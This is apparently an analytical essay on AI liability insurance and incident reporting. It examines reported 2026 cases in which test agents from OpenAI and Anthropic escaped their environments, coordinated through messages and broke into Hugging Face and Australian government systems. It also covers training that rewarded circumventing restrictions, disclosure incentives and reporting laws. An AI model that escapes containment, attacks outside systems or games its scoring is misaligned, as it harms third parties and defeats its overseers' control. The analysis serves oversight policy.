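| Known damage | Passwords and private code copied | Passwords and user data copied, records deleted, malicious package on 15 computers | Non-public data and program files read |
| Who could claim | Hugging Face and users of two other services | The organisations that the models entered | The Australian government |
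| Time from discovery to notifying the victim | About two days | Three days for the first three cases | 29 days or more |
| Public insurance claim | None | None | None |

The victims don't seem to have published figures for their losses. They would have had to investigate, replace passwords and repair systems, and a cyber insurer might pay for that work. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer. Coverage under the developer's own liability policy might depend on whether a rogue agent counts as a "user".

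As of early December 2026 there was no public sign that any of these cases had led to a claim, a higher premium or a new exclusion. That is weak evidence that nothing happened, because insurers and their customers rarely publish such details and most policies renew only once a year. Insurers had also been adding AI exclusions since January, so it would be hard to attribute a new one to the break-ins.

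The break-ins cost OpenAI a great deal, apart from any insurance premium. In October OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to look for other incidents. At that rate, 18 days of searching would cost $9 million, which is what a year of OpenAI's reported insurance cover might cost. The delays to research probably cost more, and liability insurance doesn't usually cover a company's own delays.

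### What made the developers change

Knowing about the danger wasn't enough to make OpenAI change. Some of its staff knew in May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet, but testing continued. OpenAI made its big changes after the attack had harmed another company and become public. It paused reinforcement learning for the models it planned to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to safety work. It cited the abilities of its next model, Astra, as a separate reason for tighter safeguards, so the attack does not explain all of the response.

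Regulators probably mattered less at first, since the pause was already under way when Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August. Politicians were putting pressure on the company before then. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a 10 August article on the US congressman's website, reports growing efforts in Washington to pass an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI may have acted partly to head off such laws, but the timing alone doesn't show whether it did.

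Anthropic is better evidence that internal policy can change what a developer does. It stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, when no victim had complained, although it was looking only because OpenAI had spoken up. Some of its safety work had begun earlier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as loopholes. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This is Anthropic's own account, and it admits that the work overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened.

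Publicity sped up reporting. Soon after the Medicare breach became public, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon attributed the speed to new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training misuses the internet. The company had also decided to notify victims before it fully understood an incident.

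Some of these changes are temporary. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August. OpenAI was restarting work as it met new security requirements, but said in August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. The more lasting changes are to monitoring, to the environments in which agents run and to the rules for stopping a test. OpenAI staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If OpenAI had applied that rule on 27 June and rated the alert as severe, the evaluation might have stopped two weeks before the break-in.

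Both companies are also changing how they train models, which matters more for uninsurable risk. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions to finish tasks. Nobody had ever seen its models solve 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

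Anthropic tested the same idea by training a large model on 80 real tasks with known loopholes. In simulations, the model broke out of its environment and attacked outside systems more than the company's released models did. This further supports closing loopholes, the control that worked best in Jose and Stastny's independent experiment with a smaller model. But the attacks were simulated, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its precautions work. It also could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to any single cause.

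Precautions like these could have a high elasticity, and there is no sign that an insurer asked for them. The incidents therefore suggest that developers can learn from near misses, but they don't show that developers need insurance to do so.

### Seven lawsuits over chatbots

Claims over chatbots and mental health fit liability insurance much better. In November 2025, families and users filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Four concern people who killed themselves after conversations with ChatGPT. The other plaintiffs say the chatbot encouraged delusions, some of which led to hospital treatment. Each case has an identifiable victim and a kind of injury juries are used to valuing, so a liability insurer can cover it unless the policy contains one of the new exclusions for bodily injury from generative AI.

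OpenAI had already made several changes to ChatGPT by then, mostly after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025. It introduced parental controls, sent some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer, and trained ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress. These changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone, because the press was also covering the deaths and the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots.

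These changes could save lives, but most of them have an elasticity of about zero. Parental controls on a teenager's account would not keep an agent inside its test environment. Training a model not to encourage delusions might do slightly more, if it also made the model more honest in other situations. Petrova and Burden's correlations between behaviours can't show whether the training would have that effect.

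Like the Raines, the plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of cutting safety testing short to beat a rival, and this accusation is more relevant to catastrophe. If the plaintiffs won, insurers might reward longer testing, but they would mostly want tests for the harms in the lawsuits. A month of testing how a chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers would reveal little about what the same model does when it can't solve a hacking task.

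The comparison with the break-ins counts somewhat against the view that insuring ordinary AI harms lowers the risk of catastrophe. The break-ins led developers to change how they train and contain their most capable models, although no insurer is known to have paid anything for them, while the harm that insurers could price led mainly to changes in a consumer product.

### What it costs to admit a near miss

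An insurer learns about most losses when somebody files a claim. Hugging Face noticed its attackers, but two of Anthropic's victims did not, and the Australian government probably would not have noticed either. If the developers had kept quiet, those last cases might never have appeared in any insurer's records.

Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has broken into a company that hasn't noticed. Telling the company would cost the developer $2 million in damages and higher premiums. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody finds out anyway, so silence has an expected cost of $100,000. For honesty to be cheaper, the law would need a further penalty of $38 million for concealment:

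5% × ($2 million + $38 million) = $2 million

| | Ordinary damages and premiums | Near-miss damages |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Penalty needed if 5% of hidden breaches come to light | $38 million | $38 billion |
| Penalty needed if 50% come to light | $2 million | $2 billion |

The right-hand column uses the $2 billion award from Weil's drug trial. Charging developers for near misses gives them a much stronger reason to prevent them, but also to hide them. If a hidden near miss has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty needed to deter hiding it is more than any developer could insure. An undiscovered near miss also leads to no award, so it does nothing for Weil's plan. Better detection would solve more of the problem than higher fines.

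Real developers have other reasons to be open. Employees may talk, a victim may find the intrusion in its own records, and a company that hid a break-in would look far worse than one that admitted it. There is no evidence that OpenAI meant to conceal the Medicare breach. Kwon said the company wanted to understand the facts first and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter.

Still, all these companies disclosed when disclosure carried fairly little risk. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare hack minor, and OpenAI was not expected to face penalties for it, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. If disclosing its part in the July attack had exposed OpenAI to a $2 billion award, its lawyers might have insisted on saying less. Anthropic might then not have searched its own records,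 and the review that uncovered the Medicare breach might have stayed internal.

OpenAI let in outside investigators voluntarily but still controlled what they could examine. The investigators, from METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. OpenAI described those warnings in its own report, and the investigators said they had noted any other removals that were important to their conclusions. But an insurer setting a premium would most want to know why staff had let the tests continue, and the investigators had no mandate to examine that.

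According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Insurance contracts could encourage some reporting. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, but will also pay for a later claim if the customer reported the underlying event during that time. A developer that fears a future policy will exclude such claims therefore has a reason to tell its insurer about a break-in now. This works only for events that could plausibly lead to a claim, so it wouldn't have applied to the message that one agent left for others on 12 May, which hurt nobody. The insurer also has no duty to tell anyone else.

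### What the law makes developers report

In October OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to report incidents like these, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Breach notification laws would probably not have required a report, because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had taken personal information from Medicare.

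California's frontier AI transparency act, S.B. 53, has applied since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But most of the incidents it lists involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has already begun, whereas the break-ins injured nobody.

The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. A regulator could argue that the Hugging Face attack qualified, because agents evaded OpenAI's controls in a test of hacking rather than of deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program rather than OpenAI, or that the risk of catastrophe had not risen materially. The state keeps individual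 reports confidential, so the public can't tell whether any developer filed one.

The act therefore works best for incidents that would be hard to hide anyway. It does much less for near misses, which developers can hide most easily. Its maximum penalty of $1 million is also less than the $2 million that a developer loses by being honest in the example above, so it would be too small even if half of all hidden breaches were discovered.

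Australia may adopt a broader reporting duty. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one that asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, within a time limit, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Such a rule could cover an agent that leaves its test environment without hurting anyone. The reports would come close to what an insurer needs to know, because they would be required when a safeguard fails, even if there is no loss.

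Australia's proposed duty to report AI breaches is not yet law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the published recommendations create no rule and set no start date, although the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) makes the duty sound settled. The government plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm, while companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties.

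That protection reduces the incentive to conceal. In the example, if a developer that reported promptly paid $200,000 instead of $2 million, the penalty needed to deter concealment would fall from $38 million to $2 million. But a developer with full protection would pay nothing for its near misses and have less reason to prevent them. A law could preserve some of that incentive by protecting developers from fines while leaving them liable to the victims.

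Insurers would benefit only if they could see the reports. California will publish anonymous summaries from 2027, which may show how often incidents happen across the industry but not which developer is careless. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. An insurer could require the same reports as a condition of cover without waiting for legislation, but it would first need customers among the developers whose near misses matter most.
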